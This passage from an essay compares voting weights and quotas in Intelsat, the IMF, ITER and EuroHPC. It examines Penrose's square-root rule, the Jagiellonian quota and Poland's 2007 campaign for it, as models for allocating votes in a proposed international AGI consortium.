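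The United States could not stop the board by staying away either, because a meeting was valid with up to three governors absent. It also had little control over which decisions counted as substantive. The chairman decided this, and two thirds of the governors present and voting could overrule him. Procedural decisions needed only a simple majority of governors. Each governor had one vote in both cases. In an AGI consortium, members might well disagree about whether a model update was routine or a major decision. A leading state with 40% of the votes would have far less influence over how the update was classified if each member had one vote on that question.

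### The IMF and ITER: high quotas and unanimity

The IMF does not cap its largest member's votes and relies on high voting thresholds instead. With 16.49% of the votes, the United States can block decisions that need 85%, but not those about the Fund's investments, which need only 70%.

Changing the members' financial subscriptions, which determine most of their votes, also needs an 85% majority, so the United States can veto a reduction in its own weight. It has a strong reason to do so, because it would lose its veto on such decisions if its share fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Forethought's survey reports that the 85% quota is holding up a reform, even though China and Europe have too few votes for the size of their economies and the United States has too many. The IMF's rule lets weights diverge from the economic facts that once justified them, whereas Intelsat in 1964 had a date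 for reconsidering its rules.

Some lenders in the World Bank group count members as well as votes. The International Development Association, which lends to the poorest countries, requires three fifths of its members, holding four fifths of the votes, to amend its founding agreement. Large contributors therefore cannot amend it alone, even if they hold four fifths of the votes.

ITER, an international project to build an experimental fusion reactor, is closer in purpose to an AGI consortium. Its members include the United States, China and Russia. According to Forethought's survey, ITER bases voting weights on contributions, which are 45.6% for Europe and 9.1% for each of the other six members. The survey does not give the quota for weighted votes, which would greatly affect members' voting power. The table shows the Banzhaf index for two possible quotas.

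| Quota | Partners Europe needs to pass a decision | Can Europe block alone? | Europe's share of voting power | Each other member's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 1 | No | 84% | 2.7% |
| Two thirds | 3 | Yes | 41% | 9.8% |

Under a simple majority, Europe could win with any one partner, while the other six would all have to vote together to win without it. The two-thirds quota gives Europe a veto but brings each member's voting power much closer to its contribution.

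ITER also requires unanimity for many important decisions, including the budget, the choice of director-general, changes to cost sharing, new members and amendments. Europe pays five times as much as India but has no more power over these matters. This protects small contributors from a dominant one, but it also lets any of them hold up the budget, and an AGI consortium competing with private companies could hardly risk such delays.

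### EuroHPC: a different vote for each kind of decision

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys and runs Europe's public supercomputers and now also supports AI gigafactories. Its governing board has one representative from the European Commission, acting for the European Union, and one from each participating state. The Union always has half the votes and must cast them together, so it can block any decision but cannot pass one alone.

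Under the 2021 regulation, the rules for the states' half of the votes vary by decision. The amending regulation of January 2026 extends two of the existing rules to gigafactories. Both regulations are on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Decisions | States' votes | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| General administration, including the director and the administrative budget | Equal for all participating states | The Union and half of the states' votes |
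| Programmes for supercomputers and gigafactories, and choosing who will host or run them | EU member states only | The Union and 55% of those states, with 65% of their population |
| Tenders for a supercomputer, and its sale or closure | In proportion to contributions to that machine | 75% of all votes |
| Matters concerning a gigafactory's public governance body | In proportion to financial contributions to that gigafactory | 75% of all votes |

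Research programmes have to pass two ballots. One gives the states equal votes and has a 55% threshold, and the other requires the double majority of states and population.

EuroHPC uses a population test for some of its most important decisions on AI. A state that pays nothing towards a gigafactory can still vote on which consortium will build it. The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) would have allocated votes by contribution, with a 75% quota, for every gigafactory decision. But the Parliament only had a right to be consulted, and the Council, where national governments sit, adopted the population test for most of these decisions. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025) lists new voting rights among its main changes to the Commission's proposal, but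 the only reason it gives is that they fit the board's new tasks. Another reason may be that a programme covers several gigafactories, and a state's contribution to one is a poor guide to how much say it should have over the others.

Contribution still determines votes on a gigafactory's public governance body, which represents the Commission and the states that pay for the gigafactory. The private consortium needs this body's approval to make sensitive access agreements with foreign organisations, change the ultimate ownership or significantly change the gigafactory's purpose. The Union has 50% of the votes, so the required 75% majority needs the Union and at least half of the states' votes. A state that pays more than half of the states' total contribution can therefore block a decision alone, or pass one with only the Union's support.

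Most of the money for a gigafactory may come from companies, which have no votes on the board. The Union pays up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and the participating states together must pay at least as much. The private consortium pays the rest and runs the gigafactory. The Council of the European Union estimates that each gigafactory will cost €3 to €5 billion in total. The Union and the states receive computing time in exact proportion to what they pay, much as Abecassis and colleagues suggest for their partnership. In an AGI consortium, computing time would probably not make up for a state having few votes on decisions that affect its security.

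### Using these limits when one member has 93%

If votes in a G7 AGI consortium followed computing power, the United States would have 93% and the other six members 7%. Intelsat's 1964 rule would then be unworkable. A decision would need 12.5 points more than the American share, or 105.5% of the votes, and even the lower margin of 8.5 points would require 101.5%. A treaty could instead require a share of the other members' votes. Intelsat's 12.5 points were originally about a third of the votes outside the United States, and its 8.5 points were a little over a fifth.

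A 40% cap would work, but the other six states' votes would then depend very little on their computing power. The United States would lose 53 percentage points, and each of the others would receive nearly 9 of them. These redistributed votes would make up almost nine tenths of the six states' total, so Canada or Italy would gain little by building another data centre. With a two-thirds quota, the United States would need about three partners to pass a decision and could block any decision alone.

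Intelsat's override would remove that veto, but "all members but three" is a much weaker test in a small group. It requires 17 members on a board of 20 but only four in the G7, so four countries with hardly any computing power could overrule the United States and two of its allies. The United States would be unlikely to accept this. An override that required all six other members would be easier to accept and would still prevent one government from blocking the rest, although any ally could preserve the American veto by siding with the United States.

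A promise to renegotiate may also be worth less than it was in 1964. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to trade later influence for early control if it expects its lead to grow. A growing lead would give the other members a reason to write the later limits into the first treaty, while the United States still needs their chipmaking equipment.

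## Weighting states by the square root of population

Penrose designed the square-root rule to give every citizen the same influence on a council's decisions, whichever state they live in, whereas weighting votes by contribution treats states as investors. He proposed the rule in 1946 for the UN General Assembly, which he and many others hoped would become a kind of federal world government, as Machover (2007) explains in *Penrose's Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers*. Under his rule, a nation of 400 million people would have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million, although it has a hundred times as many people.

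### Penrose's argument

A citizen's influence on the council is the chance of casting the decisive vote within their state multiplied by the state's voting power, so the main task is to calculate that chance.

Suppose that each citizen votes yes or no as if by tossing a fair coin, and that the number of voters is odd. One vote then tips the national result only if all the others split exactly in half. In a country of three voters, the other two can vote in four ways and disagree in two of them, so the chance is one half. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, of which 6 are ties, and the chance is 37.5%. In a country of *N* voters it is

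$$P = \binom{N-1}{\frac{N-1}{2}} \times \frac{1}{2^{N-1}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi N}}$$

The first part is the number of possible ties divided by the number of ways the others can vote. The approximation on the right comes from Stirling's formula, a standard shortcut for large factorials, and is close even for small electorates.

| Voters | Exact chance of being decisive | Approximation |
|---|---|---|
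| 3 | 50% | 46.1% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 35.7% |
| 101 | 7.96% | 7.94% |
| 1,001 | 2.52% | 2.52% |

The square root appears because the results of coin tosses cluster around the middle. The number of heads typically differs from half the number of tosses by about 5 in 100 tosses and by about 50 in 10,000. A hundred times as many tosses therefore spread the result over only ten times as many likely values, so an exact tie is only ten times rarer.

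In a state with 1 million voters, a citizen has about 1 chance in 1,250 of being decisive at home. In a state with 64 million, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, or an eighth as large, so the larger state needs eight times the voting power in the council to give its citizens equal influence. If it had 64 times the power, each of its citizens would have eight times as much influence as a citizen of the smaller state. In general, the chance of being decisive at home is inversely proportional to the square root of *N*, so equal influence requires each state's voting power to be proportional to the square root of *N*.

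Germany has 160 times as many voters as Luxembourg, but a German voter has about 1/13 of a Luxembourger's influence at home, not 1/160 as most people would guess. A column on the economics site VoxEU explains that any one winning majority is less likely to depend on a particular German, but there are also many more possible majorities in which a German could be decisive.

Penrose's rule sets each state's voting power but not the number of votes needed to produce it. If the states of 64 million and 1 million people were the only members and had 8 votes and 1 vote, the larger one would have all the power under a simple majority. Machover estimates that with about 15 or more members, a designer can find votes that come very close to the intended powers at any quota. A smaller consortium would have to calculate the Banzhaf index for each set of votes it considered, and might find that none matches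 the intended powers well.

The derivation makes four assumptions:

- Citizens make up their minds independently of one another.
- Each citizen is as likely to vote yes as no.
- A government votes as the majority of its citizens want.
- Every decision is a choice between yes and no.

Even a small departure from the second assumption, that each citizen is equally likely to vote yes or no, matters. If each of a million citizens had a 51% chance of voting yes, a tie would almost never happen, so a single vote would almost never be decisive. The mathematician Werner Kirsch, in *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond*, defends the assumption by treating the proposals as random instead of the voters. Citizens judge each proposal by their own beliefs, but a council is as likely to receive a proposal as its exact opposite, and anyone who supports one will oppose the other. This is a reasonable defence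 of even chances for each citizen, but it does not make citizens independent, because a proposal that pleases one German may please most other Germans as well.

### Citizens who think alike

Kirsch derives the rule in a second way, which makes it easier to see what happens when citizens are not independent. A government that follows its national majority votes against the wishes of the minority, so on balance it represents only the margin between the two sides. If citizens of different states decide independently, the council's results come closest to a popular vote of all citizens when each state's weight equals its expected margin.

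If citizens vote by coin toss, the expected margin is about 800 votes in the state of 1 million and 6,400 in the state of 64 million, again a ratio of eight. A margin of 6,400 votes means the larger state typically splits 50.005% to 49.995%, but real electorates are rarely so evenly divided.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, compared the assumption that voters are independent with election results. They fitted curves in which the winning margin, as a share of the vote, was proportional to a power of the number of voters. That power would be −0.5 if voters were independent, making results much closer in larger electorates, and 0 if size made no difference. The best fit for state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 was −0.16. The powers for state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national elections were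 also closer to 0 than to −0.5.

California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000. If it had behaved like 38 independent Vermonts, its share of the vote for each party would have been about six times as predictable as Vermont's, but it was hardly more predictable. Gelman and colleagues attribute this to swings in opinion, such as those that follow a scandal or a recession, which move many voters in the same direction. To test this explanation, they took presidential results by congressional district, removed the national swing and assigned the districts to states at random. This removed whatever the districts of a state had in common, and the best-fitting exponent became −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 that Penrose's argument predicts.

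Party elections are imperfect evidence of how citizens would divide over a decision about AGI. On a technical question such as whether to approve a training run, many people would have no settled opinion and might follow their national media or party leaders. Their opinions would then be even less independent of one another than their votes are in elections.

Kirsch's "common belief" model describes how shared opinion affects fair weights. For each proposal, a state has a general leaning between −1 (everyone is against) and +1 (everyone is in favour), and each citizen votes independently with a probability set by that leaning. Suppose the leaning typically produces a result of 51% to 49%. The expected margin is then about 20,000 votes in the state of 1 million and 1.28 million in the state of 64 million, so the larger state should have 64 times the weight. Chance adds or removes a few thousand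 votes, which hardly matters. In the state of 64 million, chance would matter only if the typical leaning shrank to about a hundredth of a percentage point.

This assumes that shared opinion is equally strong in large and small countries. Kirsch thinks it may be weaker in large ones because their populations are more varied, in which case fair weights grow with some power of population between 0.5 and 1. He also considers citizens who have no common leaning but tend to copy one another, using a model from physics that describes how atoms in iron line up to make a magnet. Square-root weights remain fair while this tendency is weak, but above a critical strength fair weights suddenly become proportional to population. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (Kirsch and Langner, 2012) reports that at the critical strength, fair weights grow with population to the power 0.75.

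| Citizens' opinions | Fair weight grows with population to the power | Weight of 64 million people relative to 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 8 |
| Copying one another at the critical strength | 0.75 | 23 |
| As in American presidential elections, 1960–2000 | 0.84 | 33 |
| As in all the elections Gelman and colleagues studied, roughly | 0.9 | 42 |
| Equally strong shared opinion in every country | 1 | 64 |

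Gelman and colleagues hesitate to recommend a power of 0.9, because simple proportionality is close to it and easier to explain. They conclude that proportional weights are basically fair and that square-root weights are unfair to the citizens of large states.

Citizens of every member state may also share the same leaning, in which case their governments nearly always vote together and the weights hardly affect the result. Kirsch and Langner find that any set of weights is then close to the best. In an AGI consortium, this might happen after an accident that frightened people everywhere. It would be much less likely when members were deciding which country's company should build the system or where to put the data centres, because citizens would side with their own country.

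### Judging a constitution in advance

Supporters of the square-root rule know that real citizens do not vote independently. Życzkowski and Słomczyński accept that if everyone in a state voted the same way, one citizen's power would fall in proportion to population. They still think it reasonable to design a future voting system for the ideal case of independent voters. Felsenthal and Machover give the fullest justification. They use a "veil of ignorance", setting aside everything known about the members' interests, alliances and diplomatic skill, to isolate the power that comes from the voting rule. The designers of the European Union's 1995 rules did the same when they gave the four largest members ten votes each, although they surely did not expect the four to have equal influence in practice.

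This is a good reason to ignore temporary facts. Gelman and colleagues agree that it would be wrong to give Utah extra electoral votes on the grounds that it is so Republican that its voters rarely affect the outcome. But they deny that ignorance about the future justifies modeling votes as coin tosses. A designer can treat all citizens alike and still expect people in the same country to vote alike more often than people in different countries. The coin-toss model rules out this pattern, and they found no electoral system that the model fits. The economist Dennis Leech has argued for counting every combination of votes equally because each citizen has the right to vote either way. Gelman and colleagues reply that treating voters as equals does not require treating all combinations of their votes as equally likely.

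Their reply seems right. Behind a veil of ignorance, a designer could know that people in the same country tend to share news, schools and politicians, even without knowing whether France and Germany will agree about AI in twenty years. The first is true of countries generally.

Kirsch still prefers the square-root rule for constitutions, although he showed that shared opinion easily undermines it. He argues that patterns of opinion change within a few years while constitutions last much longer, and that churches, parties and unions influence Western voters less than they used to. The first point makes it unwise to fit weights to one decade's elections. The second would help the square-root rule only if shared opinion almost disappeared, because even a small shared leaning can outweigh chance. His last reason is that protecting small countries from domination by large ones matters more than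 protecting large countries from small ones. That is a political judgement about states, and a consortium could accept it without believing that citizens vote independently and at random.

### Other standards of fairness

*On the Egalitarian Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2012) contrasts equal influence with another possible aim, maximizing total welfare, which the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson examined in 2006. By this standard, a voting rule is good if citizens can expect to benefit from its decisions.

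Suppose every citizen gains one unit when the council decides as they wish and loses one unit when it does not. When the council follows a state's majority, the net gain to that state's citizens equals the margin between the two sides. If states vote independently and a simple majority decides, the best weights are therefore the expected margins, as in Kirsch's argument. These margins follow the square root of population when citizens are independent and become proportional to population when shared opinion is equally strong in every country.

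The two aims lead to different weights when some people have more at stake than others. If each citizen of one state had twice as much at stake as citizens elsewhere, that state should have twice the votes under the welfare standard but no extra votes under equal influence. In an AGI consortium, a country that depended heavily on industries that AGI would replace might claim extra votes for this reason. But members would have an incentive to exaggerate what they had at stake, and the drafters of a treaty could hardly measure it.

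Kurz and colleagues keep the aim of equal influence but drop the assumption that every decision is a yes-or-no choice. Many decisions set a quantity, such as a subsidy or an emission standard. An AGI consortium might have to set the size above which a training run needs approval. In their model, each citizen has a preferred point on the scale, and each government adopts the position of its median citizen, who has as many compatriots on one side as on the other. The council then adopts the weighted median of the governments' positions, which no alternative can beat by a majority of the votes.

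They prove that, with many states, a government's chance of determining the result is proportional to its weight multiplied by how densely its likely positions cluster around the centre. If citizens are independent, the median of 64 million people varies only an eighth as much as the median of 1 million, so it is eight times as likely to lie very close to the centre, where the council tends to settle. Square-root weights also give the larger state eight times the votes, making it 64 times as likely to determine the result. Because it has 64 times as many citizens, each citizen has the same influence in both states, so square-root weights are fair in this setting too.

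The advantage of a large state disappears when national opinions differ. If everyone in a country tends to shift in the same direction, the medians of large and small countries vary by similar amounts, and fair weights become proportional to population. If preferences follow a bell curve, the medians of the two states vary by the same amount to within 1% even when national shifts are typically only a hundredth as large as the differences between individuals in the same country. National shifts would probably be larger than a hundredth even on questions that mostly divide people within each country, such as how an AI should treat contested moral issues.

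The square-root result of Kurz and colleagues is also limited to simple majorities, so it would not cover the two-thirds quota in MacAskill's plan, but their case for proportionality extends to higher quotas. They recommend assigning votes so that each state's Shapley-Shubik index, and not just its number of votes, is proportional to its population.

Shared opinion can also make it impossible to give everyone an equal chance of being decisive. In *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, Grimmett (2018) compares three patterns of opinion. In an electorate of 101 people, each voter's chance of being decisive is 8% if people vote independently, and 1% if every level of support from nobody to everybody is equally likely. If each proposal appeals to either a third or two thirds of people on average, the chance is 0.02%, and it shrinks exponentially as the electorate grows. To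 equalize citizens' chances in that last case, a state of 1,001 voters would need more than 10²³ times the power of a state with 101. The expected margin is about a third of the voters in both states, so weights that follow the margin would be proportional to population.

Grimmett calls the assumptions behind the square-root rule fragile, but he proposes no other weights because he thinks the choice requires political judgement as well as mathematics. If the aim is to give citizens equal influence, the evidence favours weights much closer to proportional than to square-root. Square-root weights are easier to defend as a compromise between treating citizens equally and treating states equally.

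### Taking the square root of something else

Penrose derived the square root from the chance that a citizen will break a tie among other citizens. His argument therefore doesn't apply to computing power, GDP or equity, which are not made up of voters. A designer might still want to use the formula for these quantities because it brings the weights of large and small members closer together.

The G7 countries show how arbitrary the choice of root then becomes. The United States has 93% of their AI computing power. If the other six countries had equal amounts, the United States would have 60% of the votes under a square-root formula and 42% under a cube-root formula. Unequal amounts would raise its square-root share further. Under a simple majority, the choice between the two formulas could therefore decide whether the United States can pass everything alone, and Penrose's argument gives no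 reason to prefer either.

Governments can still agree on a square root as a convenient compromise. Before the European Union's Nice conference of 2000, Sweden suggested Council votes roughly proportional to the square root of population. VoxEU presents this as support for Penrose's rule, but according to Machover, Sweden mainly wanted a tidy way to continue the existing practice of giving larger states more votes, but less than in proportion to their populations. Kurz and colleagues found that the votes the Union used in 2012 also came close to a square root, growing with population to the power of 0.47.

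Taking the square root of contributions would weaken the incentive to contribute, because a member would have to pay four times as much to double its votes. It would also reward anyone who could divide a contribution among several holders. One investor with 100 shares would have 10 votes, while 100 investors with one share each would have 100 votes between them. If companies could hold voting equity, they could multiply their votes by splitting their shares among subsidiaries.

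Populations raise the same problem when states form a union. Grimmett lists the square roots of the 27 EU members' populations in millions, which add up to about 91. As a single member with nearly 450 million people, the Union would have about 21 votes. The United States, with 340 million, would have about 18. If the 27 joined separately and voted together, they would have almost five times as many votes as the United States, with only about a third more people. Penrose's argument does not support this result, because it treats any group that votes as a block as one state. A treaty would have to settle whether the Union joins as one member or as 27 before it adopts the formula.

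The consortium would also have to define population. The derivation of the square-root rule counts voters, but treaties usually count all residents, including children and foreigners. Counting residents gives each person who votes more power when turnout is low, but Gelman and colleagues accept this because those voters represent the whole population.

The remaining assumption is that governments do what their citizens want, which Kirsch admits may be "a little naive" even in democracies. Citizens choose a government for its whole programme, and few would choose one for its position on AI training runs. Where citizens do not elect their government, the argument fails completely. Citizens with no chance of changing their government's vote have no influence on the council through it, so no weight can give them the same influence as voters in a democracy.

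If China joined an AGI consortium, square-root weights would give it about twice as many votes as the United States, because it has about four times as many people. Members could justify this by arguing that AGI will affect Chinese citizens as much as anyone else, and that their government will at least partly defend their interests. But this argument supports votes in proportion to population at least as well as votes by its square root, because it is based on how many people a decision affects.

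## Setting the quota: the Jagiellonian compromise

A treaty can set voting power only indirectly, through the votes it gives each state and the quota it chooses. Votes proportional to the square root of population produce voting power in the same proportion only if the quota is right for those votes.

Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2012) use an imaginary union of seven states that is small enough to check by hand. One state has 49 million people, three have 16 million each and three have 1 million each. Under the square-root rule, the largest state gets 7 votes, the 16-million states get 4 each and the 1-million states get 1 each, for a total of 22. The table shows each state's share of voting power, measured by the normalised Banzhaf index.

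| Votes needed to pass | Large state (31.8% of votes) | Each medium state (18.2%) | Each small state (4.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 42.9% | 16.2% | 2.9% |
| 14 | 30.1% | 18.4% | 4.9% |
| 16 | 34.9% | 18.1% | 3.6% |
| 17 | 27.0% | 16.2% | 8.1% |
| 22 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Under a simple majority of 12 votes, the large state's share of power is far larger than its share of the votes. Under unanimity, all seven states have equal power. The states' shares of power are closest to their shares of the votes when a proposal needs 14 votes, or about 64% of the total.

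### A quota at which power matches votes

In 2004 Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski, of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków, looked for such a quota for the European Union, which then had 25 members. As they describe in *Penrose voting system and optimal quota*, they gave each state votes in proportion to the square root of its population, divided its share of the power by its share of the votes, and plotted this ratio against the quota. All 25 curves crossed at almost the same point, a quota of 62%, where each state's share of the power nearly equalled its share of the votes. With 27 members and a quota of 61.4%, Germany would have 9.55% of the votes and 9.54% of the power, and Malta 0.66% of each.

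The press called this system the Jagiellonian compromise. It would have given the largest states more power than the Treaty of Nice did, which set the Union's voting rules at the time, but less than the double majority that later replaced them.

Finding the exact quota takes a computer, but a formula comes close. If the member states have populations *N*₁ to *N*ₘ, the quota is approximately

$$q \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\sqrt{N_1 + N_2 + \dots + N_m}}{\sqrt{N_1} + \sqrt{N_2} + \dots + \sqrt{N_m}}\right)$$

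Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, explain why the quota formula works. If each state votes yes or no by tossing a coin, the yes side gets half of all votes on average, and in a large council its total roughly follows a bell curve. The formula puts the quota one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread) above that average.

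A state is decisive when the other states' yes votes fall short of the quota by no more than its own votes. Its power is therefore the area of a strip under the curve as wide as its number of votes. A bell curve is almost straight one standard deviation from the centre, where it stops bending downwards and starts to level off. The area of a strip there depends almost entirely on its width, so a state with twice the votes has about twice the power.

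In the seven-state union, the total population is 100 million and its square root, counting in millions, is 10. The square roots of the separate populations add up to 22. The formula gives ½ × (1 + 10/22), or 72.7%, which is 16 votes. That is two more than the best quota in the table. The formula does much better for the Union:

| EU members | Best quota found by computer | Quota from the formula |
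|---|---|---|
| 15 (1995) | 64.4% | 64.9% |
| 25 (2004) | 62.0% | 62.2% |
| 27 (2007) | 61.5% | 61.6% |

Britain's departure and Croatia's arrival have hardly changed the result. With the population figures Grimmett lists for the present 27 members, the formula still gives about 61.6%.

The best quota falls towards 50% as a council grows, because the share of votes in favour clusters more tightly around half when more members vote at random. For councils with random populations, Słomczyński and Życzkowski found an average best quota of 66.0% with 10 members and 61.4% with 26. At the best quota, the chance that a randomly chosen coalition can pass a proposal stays near 16% in large councils, because the quota is about one standard deviation above the centre of a bell curve and about 16% of the curve lies above that point.

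A treaty that expects new members should therefore contain a formula for the quota instead of a fixed percentage. Życzkowski and Słomczyński offer a simpler version that needs only the number of members, *M*:

$$q \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\pi M}}$$

This gives 60.9% for 27 members. It is slightly less accurate, but nobody has to recalculate it when populations change.

### Exact search and rounding

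In *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union*, Kurth (2007) used a computer to check the 27-member result across all 134,217,728 possible coalitions and found that the best quota was about 61.4966%. Rounding the votes to seven decimal places improved the match very slightly, but the error was already negligible. Kurth suggests adjusting the quota and the rounding every year, because the best rounding changed between the 2006 and 2007 population figures, but that seems excessive for a council of this size.

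Rounding matters much more in a small council. Kurth gives an invented example in which four countries have 45.14%, 25.06%, 20.06% and 9.74% of the votes. The largest and smallest countries together have 54.88%, slightly more than the 54.86% held by the three smaller countries. Rounding each country's share to one decimal place reverses the order, to 54.8% and 54.9%. With a quota of 54.9%, the three smaller countries can then win together, but the largest and smallest can't.

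Rounding changed no country's weight by more than 0.04 percentage points, yet it cut the smallest achievable gap between votes and power almost in half. In a second, nearly identical council, the same rounding doubled the gap. A dispute over census figures could have the same effect in a consortium of four states.

### Changing the quotas of the existing rules

Governments that had already negotiated a voting system might prefer to change only its quotas. Kirsch and Langner (2008), in *Invariably Suboptimal*, tried this with the Nice rules and the Treaty of Lisbon's double majority. They calculated each state's power under a wide range of quotas and compared the results with the square-root ideal.

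| Rule | Largest deviation of any state from its ideal power | Share of coalitions that can pass a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Nice, as adopted | 73% | 2.0% |
| Nice, with the best quotas | 43% | 1.0% |
| Lisbon, as adopted | 138% | 12.8% |
| Lisbon, with the best quotas | 136% | 2.2% |
| Jagiellonian compromise | 0.14% | 16.4% |

The "best" quotas are those that minimize the total error across all states. For Lisbon, they are 17 of the 27 states and 77.5% of the population. These quotas cut the total error by more than half but barely reduce the largest error for any single state. Under the rule as adopted, Malta has the largest error, with about 2.4 times its ideal power. Malta has one vote in 27 when the Council counts states, whatever the population quota. The "best" quotas would also make decisions much harder to reach.

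Adding a test that counts states also makes proposals harder to pass under the Jagiellonian compromise. If a proposal also needs a simple majority of the 27 states, the best quota for the square-root votes rises to about 64.7%, and the share of coalitions that can pass it falls to about 10%. Kurth finds that if the proposal needs 18 states instead, the best quota is 78.4% and only about one coalition in 180 can pass it. A consortium that wanted both square-root votes and a founders' test like MacAskill's would have to accept a looser match between votes and power, or make very few decisions.

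### Other reasons for choosing a quota

Machover considers the Jagiellonian quota ideal or close to it, but advises supporters of the square-root rule not to insist on it. In a large council such as the Union's, plain square-root votes come nearly as close to the ideal at any quota from 55% to 69%, so governments can choose a quota in that range for other reasons.

The Jagiellonian compromise is only partly transparent. Anyone can work out square-root votes from population figures, and at the Jagiellonian quota these votes are an accurate guide to each state's voting power. But hardly anyone outside the field could follow the argument for 61.5%, so the quota may look arbitrary.

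Another aim, besides making citizens' influence equal, is to maximise it. A quota just over half does this best. It also minimises the average margin by which citizens who disagree with the council's decision outnumber those who agree. Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculate that raising the quota from half to the Jagiellonian level cuts each state's chance of being decisive by about 39%. Citizens' influence remains equal but falls by the same proportion.

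A low quota also makes it easier to pass decisions. Machover considers the chance of passing a proposal in a 27-member body dangerously small once the quota reaches about 73%. Sweden's 2000 plan set a quota of 71.57%, which was close to that level and also too high for members' power to match their votes well.

Governments often want a higher quota because it protects existing arrangements and makes blocking easier. Machover observes that they generally care more about stopping decisions than passing them. In 2007 the EU's four largest states, Germany, France, Britain and Italy, wanted to be able to block together. With square-root votes they would have had about 34% of the total, so they would have needed a quota of about 67%. At 61.5% they would have needed a fifth state, such as Spain.

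| Aim | Quota for a 27-member council |
|---|---|
| Most influence for citizens, and easiest decisions | Just over 50% |
| Power that matches square-root votes | 61.5% |
| Joint veto for the four largest states | About 67% |
| Extra protection for existing rules | Two thirds or more |

An AGI consortium could set different quotas for different decisions. For example, it could require two thirds to release a model's weights and a simple majority to pause a training run, which would make the more cautious choice easier in both cases. Two thirds is within Machover's range of 55% to 69%, so a consortium of 15 or more members could combine it with square-root votes with little loss of equality.

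The argument for any particular number is also only as good as the argument for square-root power. Grimmett points out that the Jagiellonian quota depends on the same assumptions as the weights, though he credits the system with clear principles and with coping well with changes in population. If citizens of the same country tend to think alike, fair power is closer to proportional, and a quota that matches power to square-root votes reproduces the wrong distribution very accurately. A designer could still use the method with other votes. For weights *w*₁ to *w*ₘ that add up to 1, the general formula is

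$$q \approx \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \sqrt{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_m^2}\right)$$

### Why small councils need their own calculation

The formula relies on a smooth bell curve, which a small council does not produce. It also requires that no state have a large share of the total population or, in the general version, that no weight be large compared with the square root in the formula. Weights proportional to population or computing power are more likely to violate this condition than square-root weights.

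The formula works badly for the seven-state union, since almost half the union's people live in one state. Its quota of 16 votes gives that state a veto, because the other six have only 15 votes between them. At the better quota of 14, those six can pass a proposal on their own. The treaty's wording would also affect each state's power. Each small state has 3.6% of the power if a proposal needs "at least 16" votes, but 8.1% if it needs "more than 16".

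Some small councils have no good quota at all. Suppose four states have 4 million people each and a fifth has 1 million, so their square-root votes are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The small state has 11% of the votes, but it is as powerful as each of the others if a proposal needs 5, 7 or 9 votes, and has no power if a proposal needs 6 or 8. Słomczyński and Życzkowski mention councils with one small state and an even number of equal large ones as exceptions to their result, and quote the economist Ines Lindner, who calls such cases contrived. That may be true for a union of 27, but an AGI consortium could plausibly consist of a handful of similar-sized powers and one small partner.

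A small consortium can skip the formula, because nine members can form only 512 coalitions and a computer can test every quota at once. Its designers should check:

- how far each member's Banzhaf index is from the intended power at each possible quota
- whether the largest member has a veto, and whether any member has no power
- whether the result survives small changes in the population figures or the rounding
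- what happens if a member joins or leaves

If no quota gives acceptable results, they can try votes that are not exact square roots.

### Poland's campaign and later revivals

Several international associations have used square-root votes, including the International Genetics Federation and the World Federalist Movement, according to Słomczyński and Życzkowski. None of their examples is an organisation of governments. About 50 scientists recommended the Jagiellonian compromise to European governments in an open letter in 2004, and Poland took it up in 2007, when the EU was negotiating what became the Treaty of Lisbon.

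Poland's president, Lech Kaczyński, and his twin brother Jarosław, the prime minister, campaigned under the slogan "square root or death", as the Centre for European Reform's *What the summit says about the EU* recounts. At the Brussels summit in June, German Chancellor Angela Merkel refused to reopen the question of voting, and the brothers threatened to veto the whole agreement. They had also shocked other diplomats by citing Poland's destruction in the Second World War as a reason to give it more votes, the German broadcaster DW reported. Only the Czechs supported the Polish formula, and only tentatively, according to the Centre for European Reform, which dismissed the formula as "pure political fiction".

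Poland gave way after Merkel threatened to start drafting the treaty without its agreement, according to European Sources Online's *The reform treaty*. In return, the other governments postponed the double majority until 2014. For three years after that, any country could still ask for a vote under the Nice rules, the journalist Dana Spinant reported. Poland also obtained a clause requiring the Council to delay a decision, with no formal time limit, if opponents had three quarters of the population or of the states needed to block it, according to DW.

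The economist Richard Baldwin (2007) concluded that Poland had won, because it kept the Nice rules until 2017. Kirsch and Langner's figures support him for that period. Poland had 7.4% of the voting power under Nice, more than the 6.4% it would have had under its own square-root proposal. From 2017, however, its share would fall to 5.6% under the double majority. Germany had 7.8% under Nice and would have had 9.4% under the Jagiellonian compromise, but it would get 11.5% under the double majority, so it had good reason to wait for that rule.

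The idea has resurfaced mainly in countries that would gain from it. In *PROPOSAL for reforming voting rules in the Council of the European Union* (2021), the Hungarian institute Századvég proposed the Jagiellonian compromise with a quota of 61%. It calculated that the combined power of Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia would rise from 13% to 16%. In a speech in Prague in November 2025, *My vision of the direction in which the European Union should go*, Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, called for Council voting that would end the "excessive advantage" of large countries. He did not mention square roots, and admitted that his programme had little chance of success.

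The EU may soon have to reconsider its voting rules because Ukraine and other countries hope to join. But as of September 2026, no major voting reform was seriously under discussion, according to Hansen and Sørensen's *The Uncomfortable Truth About EU Enlargement* (2026). They examine a Franco-German working group's proposal to keep the double majority and change only its two quotas.

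## The European Union's double majority

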